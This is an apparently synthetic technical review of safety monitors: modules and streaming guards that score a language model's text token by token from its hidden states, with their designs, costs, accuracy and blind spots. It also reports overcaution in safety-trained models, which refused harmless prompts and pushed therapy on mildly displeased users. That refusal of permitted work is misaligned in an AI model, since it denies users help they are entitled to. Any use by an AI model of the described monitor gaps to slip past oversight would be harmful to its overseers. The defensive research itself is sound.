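# Parallel modules that score a language model's output as it is written

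## Three ways to supervise what a language model writes

A parallel module is a second neural network that runs beside a language model and scores its text as the model writes it. The score can measure safety, factual correctness or any other quality for which labelled examples exist. The language model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Researchers at Meta proposed this arrangement in September 2024 under the name Doppelgänger. They gave a design and a proof but no experiments. Other groups have since built and tested closely related systems. The appeal rests on two claims, that using a separate network to score the text does not make the language model any less useful, and that the scoring can keep pace with the writing.

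### How a language model writes

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other positions in the text into each position's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The vector that a layer computes at one token position is called a hidden state. The largest version of LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, vectors of 8,192 numbers, 64 layers and about 137 billion weights (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022).

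To choose the next token, the model needs only the top layer's hidden state at the last position. A final linear step turns that state into one number for every entry in the vocabulary, and a normalisation turns those numbers into probabilities. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_t$ the response so far, the model has now computed

$$p(y_{t+1}\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

A sampling procedure draws one token from this distribution. Before fine-tuning, for example, LaMDA drew only from the 40 most probable tokens. The program appends the drawn token to the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far, and runs the model again. A response of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 runs, each on a prefix one token longer than the last.

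In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the model computes the hidden state at position 50, a restriction called the causal mask gives positions 51 and later a weight of zero. The mask is needed because the model learns to predict every next token of a text in parallel, and if position 50 had access to token 51, the model could copy that token instead of predicting it. The mask also prevents later tokens from changing a hidden state that has already been computed, so the program can store earlier results instead of recomputing them.

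A language model computes new hidden states for every token anyway, so a module attached to them can use them without extra computation to produce them. But a score at token 50 covers only an unfinished text. If the response goes wrong at token 60, only scores from that token onwards can reflect what was written there.

### Helpfulness and the things that compete with it

Helpfulness means, roughly, how well a response does what the user asked, and nobody has a much sharper definition. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let paid crowdworkers decide what the word meant. In *Doppelgänger's Watch*, which introduced the Doppelgänger proposal, Ghasemlou, Moon and colleagues (2024) treat helpfulness as a language model's core capability and group the other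 qualities (factual correctness, bias, sentiment, compliance with a policy) separately. A supervision score is a number that rates a response on one of these other qualities.

The two groups can conflict, and Bai and colleagues are usually cited for this. Their crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two candidate responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful one. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* one. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, networks that predict which of two responses people would prefer. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. Scores below chance mean that the two qualities were opposed rather than merely unrelated, at least on these prompts, as one would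 expect when a user asks for help robbing a bank.

The next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the preference model. At an early stage, many of the resulting models recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since refusals are easy to learn and score well on harmlessness. The way the data was collected contributed to the problem. Because workers had marked the worse response, the data contained many examples of what to avoid and almost none of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Increasing the share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

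Training a model for safety can also reduce its general ability, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. Bai and colleagues' results show much less conflict than their reputation suggests. Their small models lost a great deal of ability, but the models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better after training on standard language tests without worked examples in the prompt, and no worse with them. The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness also eased with size. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold in training, the smallest preference model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest 1.5%. They caution that they had collected the feedback with the 52-billion model, which may have favoured it.

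### How the conflict stands now

More recent work concentrates on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the tax on such models a formal definition. Let $J_r(\theta)$ be the average score on harmless reasoning tasks of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the weights before safety training. The tax is

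$$\mathcal{T}_r = \max\bigl(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\bigr).$$

They also show where it comes from. Suppose one training step serves both aims, with $g_s$ the gradient of the safety loss, $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss and $\eta$ the step size. To first order, the safety part of the step changes the reasoning loss by $-\eta\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$. Reasoning therefore improves if the gradients broadly agree, which makes the inner product positive, and worsens if they conflict. Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting component from $g_s$ before each step. A parallel module is a blunter remedy because the safety loss never changes the language model's weights, so this term does not arise.

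Their measurements suggest that the tax is currently between negligible and moderate. They compared seven safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model that had averaged 65.50 over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. All seven scored lower, ranging from 59.95 to 64.82, the score for their own method. The small losses are within noise, since one of the tests has only 30 problems and a single extra mistake there moves the average by 0.67. The largest drop, of more than five points, is harder to attribute to noise. On a 14-billion-weight model, their method scored slightly above the starting point, 73.84 against 73.35. They also trained a 671-billion-weight model, which lost 1.34 points on the one general test they report for it. These numbers come from people promoting a method and are mostly for small open models, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial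 systems.

This training seems to do more harm by increasing refusals than by lowering test scores. Before the training, the reasoning model in the same paper refused 4.67% of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. It refused 35% after training with STAR-1, a rival method, and 22.33% after training with Sun and colleagues' own method, even though they had added harmless examples to prevent this. Refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, for example, hurts a user more than a drop of a fraction of a point on a mathematics test.

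Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. *Safety Tax* (2025), which named the effect in reasoning models, concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the effect. That is too strong, given the results for the larger models in Bai and colleagues' experiments and the 14-billion-parameter model in Sun and colleagues'. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, draws the more defensible conclusion that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume a fixed loss. The case for a parallel module is therefore weaker than it would be if the loss were unavoidable, but a loss that appears under many common training methods is still worth avoiding.

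### Train the model, check the text, or attach a module

The first way to supervise a language model (the base model from here on) is to train it on good responses or with RLHF until it mostly writes acceptable text. Training adds no computation when the model runs, since the model makes the same number of passes as before. But the model outputs only text, so an operator has no score to log or compare with a threshold. Every change of policy also requires another round of training. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from Apple, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call it highly impractical to retrain and redeploy a whole model whenever a new threat appears. They also tested safety fine-tuning on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. It raised the model's score on a test of resistance to harmful requests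 from 15 to 66, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 51.20 to 45.99.

The second way leaves the base model unchanged and passes its text to a separate classifier, often a fine-tuned language model. The safety team can replace this classifier without anyone else's approval. But the classifier has to process the whole text again with its own weights, and one as large as the base model adds 100% to the computation by Krishna and colleagues' count. Many operators settle for a smaller, less accurate one. The verdict normally arrives once the response is complete, so operators must either make users wait or let them read unchecked text. A streaming guard, a classifier that reads the text token by token, shortens the delay but still needs extra computation to process the text.

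A parallel module reads the base model's hidden states instead. The base model has to compute these anyway, so the module doesn't have to analyze the text from scratch. The simplest form is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on a hidden state. A more elaborate form is a side network, a small stack of layers that takes input from many layers of the base model. Krishna and colleagues built both kinds, and each added less than 1% to the base model's computation.

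Low cost would mean little if the scores were poor. The same researchers compared classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example receives a worse score than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing). The task was to detect invented content in summaries, and the base model was Qwen2.5-7B:

| Classifier | Extra computation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Small separate classifier, 25 million weights | comparable to the side network | 0.61 |
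| Side network | under 1% | 0.88 |
| Separate classifier as large as the base model | 100% | 0.88 |

With two other base models, the full-size separate classifier scored 0.02 and 0.04 higher, so the saving comes with only an approximate match in quality.

A parallel module can output a score at every token, and a team can retrain it without changing the base model. But the module may not work with a new base model, because it has learned to interpret the old model's hidden states and the new model's may be quite different. A separate classifier that reads text can stay in place when the operator swaps the base model.

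### LaMDA, where one model did both jobs

Some systems do not fit neatly under any of these headings. LaMDA, for example, used one set of weights both to write responses and to rate them. Thoppilan and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary dialogue and on examples that added the name of a quality and a rating after the response, such as "unsafe" followed by 0 or 1. Crowdworkers provided the safety ratings by judging responses in 8,000 dialogues.

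In use, LaMDA first wrote several complete candidate responses. The program then appended the name of a quality to each candidate and read off the probability that the model gave to the desired rating. Because the model had already processed the candidate, this took only a few additional tokens. The program threw out candidates whose safety score fell below a threshold and ranked the remainder by

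$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

Thoppilan and colleagues thus reused the base model's computation, which is the main way a parallel module saves work, two years before the Doppelgänger paper. Their method lacked the module's other advantages. It rated only finished candidates, and revising the safety ratings required fine-tuning the same weights that wrote the text.

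### The Doppelgänger proposal

Ghasemlou and seven colleagues at Meta wanted to keep that efficiency without sharing weights. Their paper describes a module with its own parameters that takes input from a frozen base model (one that training does not change) and, after each new token, predicts a supervision score for the text so far. They claim that the base model stays as helpful as before because its weights don't change, and that training takes comparatively little compute because the module uses what the base model has already learned about language. Scores arrive together with the tokens, so there is no wait for a second model. They also say the design works for any quality one wants to score, and whether the base model takes only text or also images and sound. They support the design with a lemma meant to show that separate outputs optimised for separate goals do at least as well as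 one output optimised for a mixture.

Ghasemlou and colleagues draw the module as almost identical to the base model, and a module of that size would save little computation over a full-size separate classifier. They say it could be much smaller, depending on the task, but give no sizes. They also assume that language models are inherently helpful after pre-training on large amounts of text, whereas Bai and colleagues needed a good deal of human feedback to make theirs helpful. The design doesn't depend on this assumption, since one can train a model for helpfulness first and then freeze it. A score alone also doesn't stop a bad response, and the paper leaves the handling of responses that score badly up to each application.

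The paper contains no measurements. In the abstract, Ghasemlou and colleagues deferred them to "a forthcoming publication", and in the discussion they called their absence a significant limitation and said the experiments were under way. They submitted the paper on 9 September 2024, and its public record lists only that first version. A limited search of preprints under all eight authors' names found no follow-up.

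## How the parallel module is connected to the language model

The Doppelgänger paper describes how its module connects to the language model in enough detail to write the connections as equations and check what the score can depend on. Other designs also feed the base model's hidden states into the module and send nothing back, but most of them use a far smaller module.

### The Doppelgänger wiring

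Ghasemlou and colleagues start from a base model with $N$ layers and place a second stack of $N$ layers beside it, which they call shadow layers. Both stacks begin with the same input $e$, the vectors that represent the tokens, with information about each token's position added. Let $b_i$ be the output of base layer $B_i$ and $s_i$ the output of shadow layer $S_i$. The base model runs exactly as it would alone:

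$$b_1=B_1(e),\qquad b_i=B_i(b_{i-1})\quad(i=2,\dots,N).$$

The first shadow layer also takes only $e$. Every later shadow layer takes the previous base layer's output and the previous shadow layer's output, joined end to end and passed through a linear map $W_i$:

$$s_1=S_1(e),\qquad s_i=S_i\bigl(W_i\,[\,b_{i-1}\,;\,s_{i-1}\,]\bigr)\quad(i=2,\dots,N).$$

If each vector has $d$ numbers, the joined vector has $2d$, and $W_i$ brings it back to $d$. A linear head then turns the last shadow output into the supervision score:

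$$\text{score}=U\,\mathrm{norm}(s_N)+c.$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector, and $U$ and $c$ are trained weights. Training adjusts the maps, the shadow layers and the head, but keeps every $B_i$ fixed. Each shadow layer has its own attention, so the module can collect information from earlier positions that the base model does not use. For example, a module for factual correctness might heavily weight a date in the prompt that hardly affects the base model's next-word prediction.

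With three layers, $s_2$ depends on $b_1$ and $s_1$, $s_3$ depends on $b_2$ and $s_2$, and the head takes $s_3$. The last base output, $b_3$, goes only to the part of the base model that picks the next token. With $N$ layers, the score can depend on $b_1$ to $b_{N-1}$ but not on $b_N$. Ghasemlou and colleagues don't comment on this. Their detailed description rules out input from the last layer, although they write at one point that the module gets input at the end of each of the base model's layers.

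Leaving out $b_N$ probably does little harm. The last shadow layer receives $b_{N-1}$, from which the last base layer computes $b_N$, and the two layers have about the same number of weights. Joining $b_N$ to $s_N$ just before the head would supply the missing input with almost no overhead.

### Whether the score covers the token being written

Ghasemlou and colleagues also argue, only partly correctly, that the connections let the module score a token as the base model generates it, and that without them the module would always be one token behind.

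Suppose the text ends at token 50. The base model runs on that text before the program draws token 51. A score from this run can reflect everything up to token 50 and what the base model is likely to write next, but not which token the program then draws. If the base model gives a harmless word a probability of 60% and a harmful one 40%, the hidden states are identical whichever word the program draws. The base model processes the chosen word on its next run, which it needs anyway to write token 52.

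The connections therefore provide a forecast of the next token. This forecast is as good as a score when one word is almost certain, but an operator who wants to score token 51 before any user reads it has to hold the token back for one run.

In *AERIC* (2026), which presents a monitor for harmful dialogue, the hidden state at step $t$ belongs to the prefix that ends just before token $t$. The paper calls a monitor "same-pass" if its decision uses only its own earlier values and quantities that ordinary generation has already produced. Such a monitor may not run the base model again or repeatedly call a separate guard that writes out its verdicts.

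### Probes and bottleneck layers

A linear probe has no second stack. It takes one hidden state $h$ from one layer and computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+c),$$

where $w$ has one trained weight for each number in $h$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The choice of layer matters, and nobody can read off the best one in advance. Krishna and colleagues tried every fourth layer of Qwen2.5-7B, from 4 to 28, and kept whichever worked best.

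A probe at position 50 can also use information from earlier tokens, because the base model's attention has already mixed it into the hidden state. But the probe can use only what that layer has made available in a simple form. For example, a linear classifier can't itself compare a date in a summary with the date in the source document. It will catch a wrong date only if the base model has already compared the two and the hidden state contains the result.

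Krishna and colleagues' next design adds some computation of its own. It is a stack of bottleneck layers, small feed-forward networks that compress a vector (here to 32 numbers), apply a non-linear function and expand it again. The stack takes in hidden states from every layer of the base model, so it can combine early and late layers and learn comparisons that a probe can't. It still has no attention, so it processes each position separately and can use information from elsewhere in the text only if the base model has already moved it into that position's hidden states.

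### Ladder side networks

A side network also has attention, but it is much narrower than the base model. *LST* (Sung, Cho and Bansal, 2022) introduced the standard version, ladder side-tuning, originally to adapt large frozen models to new tasks on graphics cards with little memory. Its side network is a smaller copy of the base model, with every width divided by a factor $r$. For a base model of width 768 and $r=16$, the side network has width 48.

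The connections are the rungs of the ladder. At each layer, a trained linear map $D_i$ shrinks the base model's hidden state to the side network's width, and a gate mixes it with the side network's own previous output:

$$s_i=S_i\bigl(\mu_i D_i b_i+(1-\mu_i)\,s_{i-1}\bigr),\qquad \mu_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha_i/0.1).$$

The trained number $\alpha_i$ starts at zero, which makes $\mu_i$ one half, so the two inputs begin with equal weight. If training pushes $\mu_i$ towards 1, the layer relies on the base model and discards most of what the side network has computed so far. Each layer has one gate, which uses the same $\mu_i$ for every token and every component of the vector.

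The mixture above is a restricted form of the Doppelgänger's joining map. It applies the matrix $[\,\mu_iD_i,\ (1-\mu_i)I\,]$ to the joined vector $[\,b_i;s_{i-1}\,]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The Doppelgänger can learn any matrix in its place, while the ladder learns only the shrinking map and a single mixing number. However, the ladder has one additional input, the output of the last base layer, which its last rung carries.

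The one-way connections also reduce the computation and memory needed for training. Training uses backpropagation, which works out how each trainable weight affects the final error by working backwards through the calculations that depend on it. No calculation in the base model depends on a side-network weight, so the backward pass skips the base model, and the program needn't store the base model's intermediate values for it. LoRA, a common alternative, puts small trainable matrices inside the frozen model, so the backward pass has to go through the whole model. On T5-base, a language model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, Sung and colleagues measured 17.6 GB of memory for training all the weights, 12.6 GB for LoRA and 5.5 GB for the ladder. Average scores on eight language tests were 85.2, 85.3 and 84.1, respectively. The Doppelgänger's connections also run one way, so it would avoid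 the backward pass through the base model too, although its full-width shadow stack would still need a lot of storage.

Sung and colleagues compared the ladder, which connects at many layers, with a side network connected only just before the output and with a small network that had no connections. The ladder did much better than both. This gives some support to Ghasemlou and colleagues, who argue for connections throughout the stack rather than a classification head only at the end, as in the earlier design DIRECTOR. But the tests measured general language skills, not safety.

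*Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of designs by listing which base layer feeds which side layer. In the original ladder, base layer $i$ feeds side layer $i$. In the Doppelgänger, base layer $i$ feeds shadow layer $i+1$, and the last base layer feeds nothing. A design can also send only the final base output into the bottom of a small network, or add unconnected side layers to give the module more depth. No pattern of connections was best on every task. On mathematics problems, accuracy was highest with either very few connected layers or all of them, though these results are noisy and come from one training run per setting. On two classification tasks, connections near the middle of the base model worked best. Changing the side network's width between 160 and 224 had no consistent effect. A builder will probably need to search for the right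 connections on each new task.

*HyperSafe* (2026) applies the ladder to safety, with a side network about 3% the size of the base model and the same kind of gate. After the last side layer, the program averages the hidden states over all positions, and a small network turns the average into one score for the prompt. That score determines whether the user gets the base model's response or a refusal. HyperSafe is connected like a parallel module, but it doesn't score the response as it is written.

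### Copies of the last layers

Krishna and colleagues built another kind of module by copying the last two layers of the base model and training only the copies, with LoRA. The copies receive the output of the layer below them at every position in the text. They have no direct connection to earlier layers, but each transformer layer adds its result to a running total, which should still contain much of the earlier information. Training has a good starting point because the copies begin as working, full-width layers of a language model. The researchers used this design only to steer what the base model writes, so their paper doesn't show how well it would work as a classifier.

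Using LoRA throughout the model can require a lot of computation even though it adds few parameters. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) cites LoRA-Guard, a 2024 method by Elesedy, Esperanca and colleagues that adapts guards for content moderation with few additional parameters. Krishna and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a whole model with LoRA changes all of its intermediate results, so a guard made that way can't reuse the hidden states from the base model's run. It has to process the text again in a full run of its own.

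### Guards that read only the text

A streaming guard does without the base model's hidden states. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe a version with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion weights. The program that runs the base model forwards each new token to the guard, which processes it with its own layers. If $h$ is the guard's last hidden state at that token, the response head computes

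$$x=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}}h),\qquad y=\mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{risk}}x),$$

and $y$ gives the probabilities of safe, controversial and unsafe. A parallel branch names the type of harm, and a separate pair of heads judges the user's prompt.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) has a simpler design, with a single linear layer on the final hidden state of a 0.8-billion-weight model. Its predecessor read the text and then generated a label, which would be far too slow to repeat at every token. Because of the causal mask, one run of the new guard over a response gives a verdict for every prefix. In both systems the head is essentially a probe on a network trained to judge text, whereas a linear probe on the base model has to work with hidden states used to predict the next word.

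Anyone with the text and the base model's weights can recompute its hidden states, so the hidden states contain no additional information. But a guard that reads only text lacks the weights, so it can judge what the base model has written but make only a general guess about what that model will write next. The hidden states that produce the next-token probabilities are much better evidence of what comes next. They also reflect the base model's entire input, including any hidden operator instructions that the guard didn't receive.

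One advantage of a separate guard is that its builder can tell it what to look for. *HaloGuard 2.0* puts a paragraph defining safe and unsafe responses and a list of 27 categories of harm before the conversation, so the guard processes every word with those definitions in its context. Krishna and colleagues likewise gave their separate classifiers an instruction such as "Is the given prompt harmful?" They gave their parallel modules no instruction, because adding one to the base model's input would have changed what the base model writes. A module therefore has to find signs of harm in hidden states that the base model computed without such an instruction.

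Hidden-state methods are tied to one base model, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which introduces a text-reading guard called StreamGuard, points out that they also need access to the model's internals. A company that rents its base model through another firm's interface usually receives only text, which limits it to modules that read text.

### What each design costs

The computation in each layer of the module grows roughly with the square of the module's width. A transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, with $4d^2$ in the attention step and $8d^2$ in the feed-forward network. Each weight takes about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of weights is a fair measure of computation. It leaves out the comparisons between positions, which take longer as the text grows.

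For a base model of width 4,096 with 32 layers, the total is

$$32\times12\times4096^2\approx 6.44\text{ billion weights}.$$

A side network of width 256 has $32\times12\times256^2\approx25.2$ million weights in its layers. The rungs need another $32\times4096\times256\approx33.6$ million. Together that is 58.7 million, or 0.9% of the base model. For any shrinking factor $r$, the added fraction is

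$$\frac{1}{r^2}+\frac{1}{12r},$$

where the first term covers the layers and the second the rungs. At $r=16$ the rungs already cost more than the layers, and a still narrower side network would save mostly on the cheaper part.

A full-width shadow stack has about 116% as many weights as the base model. Each shadow layer has $12d^2$ weights, the same as the base layer beside it, and its joining map adds $2d^2$, which brings it to 117% of a base layer. The figure for the whole stack is slightly lower because the first shadow layer has no joining map.

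| Design | What it receives | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | hidden state from one layer | under 0.001% |
| Side network, width 256 | hidden states from all 32 layers | 0.9% |
| Copies of the last two layers | output of layer 30 | 6% |
| Streaming guard, 0.6 billion weights | text | about 9% |
| Full-width shadow stack | token vectors, output of layers 1 to 31 | 116% |
| Streaming guard, 8 billion weights | text | about 124% |

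The Doppelgänger as drawn takes more computation than a separate classifier as large as the base model. It also isn't faster than a streaming guard of that size, because both can begin work on a token as soon as the program samples it and, with enough hardware, finish at about the same time as the base model. The extra 16% gives the module access to the hidden states. Ghasemlou and colleagues' case for efficiency therefore depends on their remark that the module could be much smaller, and the side network is the best-tested way of making it smaller.

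The estimates agree well with actual counts. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers of width 4,096, and Krishna and colleagues counted an overhead of 0.97% for the side network and 6.28% for two copied layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the bottleneck layers added 0.18% and the side network 0.77%. The side network increased running time by more than the counted overhead of roughly 1%, though the increase was still small. A pass over 32 texts of 1,000 tokens took about 5% longer with the side network attached, in code that the researchers had not optimised for speed.

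### How well the designs classify

Krishna and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of these designs. They used four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights, Mistral-7B, and Gemma2-9B) and four datasets. The datasets contain subtle hate speech (ToxiGen), unsafe prompts (AEGIS2.0), unsafe responses (BeaverTails), and summaries that may contradict their source (SummEdits). For each pairing of model and dataset, they trained a probe, a stack of bottleneck layers, and a side network on the frozen base model.

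They also trained two kinds of standalone guard. The full-size guard was the base model itself, fine-tuned with LoRA. The small guard had the same dimensions as the side network, between 25 and 51 million weights, but no access to the base model's hidden states. Before training the small guard and the side network to classify, the researchers trained both to imitate the base model's predictions on a large body of text. Comparing the small guard with the side network is therefore a fairly good test of what the hidden states contribute.

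The measure was again AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. It involves no threshold, so it doesn't tell an operator how many accurate summaries a working system would flag. SummEdits, the source of the figures given earlier for Qwen2.5-7B, separated the designs most clearly:

| Base model | Small guard | Probe | Bottleneck layers | Side network | Full-size guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
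| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The small guard does little better than guessing. Checking a summary against a document requires understanding both, which a network with 25 million weights can't do on its own. A network of the same size that takes the base model's hidden states as input performs nearly as well as a guard hundreds of times larger. This is the strongest evidence for the central idea of the Doppelgänger proposal, that a module can use the base model's understanding of language instead of learning its own.

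The probe's results depend heavily on the base model. On Qwen2.5-7B it recovers most of the gain, but on Mistral-7B it barely beats the small guard, while the side network reaches 0.90. Mistral's hidden states must contain the relevant information, but a linear classifier cannot use it, at least in the four layers that the researchers tried. A poor result from a probe is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacks useful information about a fault.

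There was much less room for improvement on the other three datasets, where the small guards already scored between 0.89 and 0.92. For hate speech, a probe was enough. It scored 0.96 to 0.98 and the side network 0.98 or 0.99, a difference that means little with 452 test examples. The task was also easier than it sounds because the researchers had removed statements that human raters placed in the middle of the toxicity scale. For unsafe prompts and responses, the side network scored 0.92 to 0.94 and the probe 0.85 to 0.92. On Mistral-7B, the probe scored 0.85 for unsafe responses, which was worse than the small guard's 0.90. A classifier with access to hidden states can therefore do worse than one that reads plain text if it is too simple to make use of them.

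When the base model was a Qwen model, the side network even beat the full-size guard by 0.01 to 0.04 on these three datasets. I would not read much into this, since a guard that starts from the same weights should be able to do nearly everything the side network can. More likely, the large guards were harder to train well on datasets of this size. Training was also unstable on Mistral and Gemma, and for those models the researchers ran everything three times and kept the run that did best on validation data.

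A more important limitation is that every text in the experiment was complete and came from a dataset. The base model processed responses that it hadn't necessarily written, and the classifier gave each one a single verdict. The results show that hidden states contain a lot of information useful for judging text, but the experiment didn't test how good a score would be at token 50 of a response that the base model is still writing.

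Zheng and colleagues tested side networks on a task closer to supervision, telling correct solutions of mathematics problems from incorrect ones. Several language models had written the solutions, which averaged 600 tokens, and half of them were wrong. The side network reached 81 to 82% accuracy on base models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights. QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form, reached 79 to 83%, and the unmodified base models reached 56 to 59%. With only 396 test solutions, the margin of error is nearly four points either way, so the test does not show a difference between the two trained methods. The experiment was small, but 380 training examples were enough to produce a usable critic without changing the base model.

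The side network did less well at judging whether English sentences are grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Zheng and colleagues' ladder scored 0.61 with Llama-3.2-3B, against 0.69 for QLoRA, and 0.58 against 0.62 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sung and colleagues had found the same weakness three years earlier, when their ladder scored 0.581 and full fine-tuning 0.628. One possible reason is that a narrow network can't recover the fine detail of a sentence's form from the base model's hidden states, whereas LoRA can change the base model's layers to make that detail recoverable. For a quality that depends on such detail, a separate classifier may be the better choice.

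## What the score predicts and where its labels come from

Krishna and colleagues trained their classifiers on finished texts with one label each. A module that scores a response at every token also needs a target for each unfinished version, and more than one target is sensible. Ghasemlou and colleagues want their module to predict the score of the text "up to and including each token", which could mean the score of the words already written or the expected score of the finished response. These differ when a response changes course partway through, and they need different labels.

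### Three possible targets

The most literal target is whether the text is already harmful. The label is 0 before the onset, which is the first token at which the response becomes unsafe, and 1 from there to the end. The label depends only on the text and the policy that defines harm, not on which model wrote the text or what that model would have written next.

For a forecast, let $R$ be the final score of the finished response. In the case of safety, take $R=1$ if a judge would call the finished response harmful and $R=0$ if not. The value of a prefix is the expected final score over all the ways the base model might continue from it:

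$$V(\text{prefix})=\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{prefix}].$$

Since $R$ is 0 or 1, this is the probability that the response will end up harmful. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition but counts a safe response as 1, so its value is one minus this probability.

The per-token version has a separate number for each token $a$ that the program might draw next:

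$$Q(\text{prefix},a)=V(\text{prefix followed by }a).$$

The value is the average of these numbers, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities:

$$V(\text{prefix})=\sum_a p(a\mid\text{prefix})\,Q(\text{prefix},a).$$

Suppose a user asks how to read a flatmate's private messages. The response begins: "Reading someone's messages without permission is illegal. That said, the easiest way is to wait until he leaves his phone unlocked." After the first sentence, the base model had a 75% chance of continuing with "I", usually on the way to a refusal, and a 25% chance of continuing with "That". If 4% of the "I" continuations and 68% of the "That" continuations end up harmful, the value after the first sentence is $0.75\times0.04+0.25\times0.68=0.20$. The targets then develop like this (the numbers are invented):

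| The text so far ends with | Onset label | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "is illegal." | 0 | 0.20 |
| "That" | 0 | 0.68 |
| "the easiest way is to" | 0 | 0.95 |
| "leaves his phone unlocked" | 1 | 0.99 |

At the end of the first sentence, the onset label is 0, the value is 0.20, and $Q$ is 0.04 for "I" and 0.68 for "That". The onset label gives an operator no warning until the harmful advice has appeared. The value gives a warning once "That" is written, but stopping every response there would be a mistake 32% of the time. With $Q$, the operator could steer the base model towards "I" before the program draws the next word.

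$Q$ is harder to compute because the hidden states at the end of the first sentence are the same whichever token comes next. The module therefore needs either one output for every token in the vocabulary or a run of the base model on each candidate. Einbinder and colleagues sample several candidate tokens and compute the value of each extended prefix. *GenARM* (2024) points out that a model that scores whole responses is inaccurate on unfinished ones, and that writing a full continuation for every candidate token takes much more compute.

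Before the program draws a token, the expected next value equals the current one. In the example, the value rises from 0.20 to 0.68 a quarter of the time and falls to 0.04 otherwise, which averages to 0.20. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and Einbinder and colleagues use this property to limit false alarms. Builders can also use it to check a module. If the module's score climbs on average over a large sample of the base model's own responses, it isn't a correct value. An onset score, by contrast, should climb, because under this labelling a response can become harmful but can never become harmless again.

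The value depends on the base model, but the onset does not. After the same opening sentence, the risk is lower if the model nearly always refuses than if it rarely does. Access to hidden states should therefore help a parallel module more with forecasting than with judging the text already written. Some builders use hidden states for judging anyway. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that accept images as well as text, uses the hidden state at each token to assess the text up to and including that token, while the same run predicts the next token.

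### Copying the final label to every prefix

The easiest way to get token labels is to judge each finished response once and give its label to every prefix. According to *Predict, Don't React*, the Constitutional Classifiers system (Sharma et al., 2025) was trained on such labels. The paper criticizes these labels for marking openings such as "I", "The" or "This" as unsafe whenever an unsafe response begins with them.

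This is true of individual labels but not of what a network learns from many of them. "The" also begins plenty of safe responses, and those contribute zeros. If the network minimises squared error, its best prediction for a prefix is the average label among all responses that begin that way, which is the value:

$$\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-R)^2\mid\text{prefix}\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{prefix}]=V(\text{prefix}).$$

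Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, has the same minimum. Training on copied labels therefore teaches the module the value, provided that the base model wrote the responses. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) adapts its version of the method from an earlier system, FUDGE, and sets the same condition. Einbinder and colleagues also train on final outcomes. Their module, a three-layer network, uses the base model's hidden state to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct will judge the finished response safe.

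Many safety datasets violate the condition. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful in normal use, and a builder balances the training data so that half of its responses are harmful. This multiplies the odds of harm for every prefix by 99. A prefix with a true risk of 1% then gets a score of 50%, and one with a true risk of 5% gets 84%. The order of the prefixes stays the same, but the scores no longer match the probability of harm in normal use.

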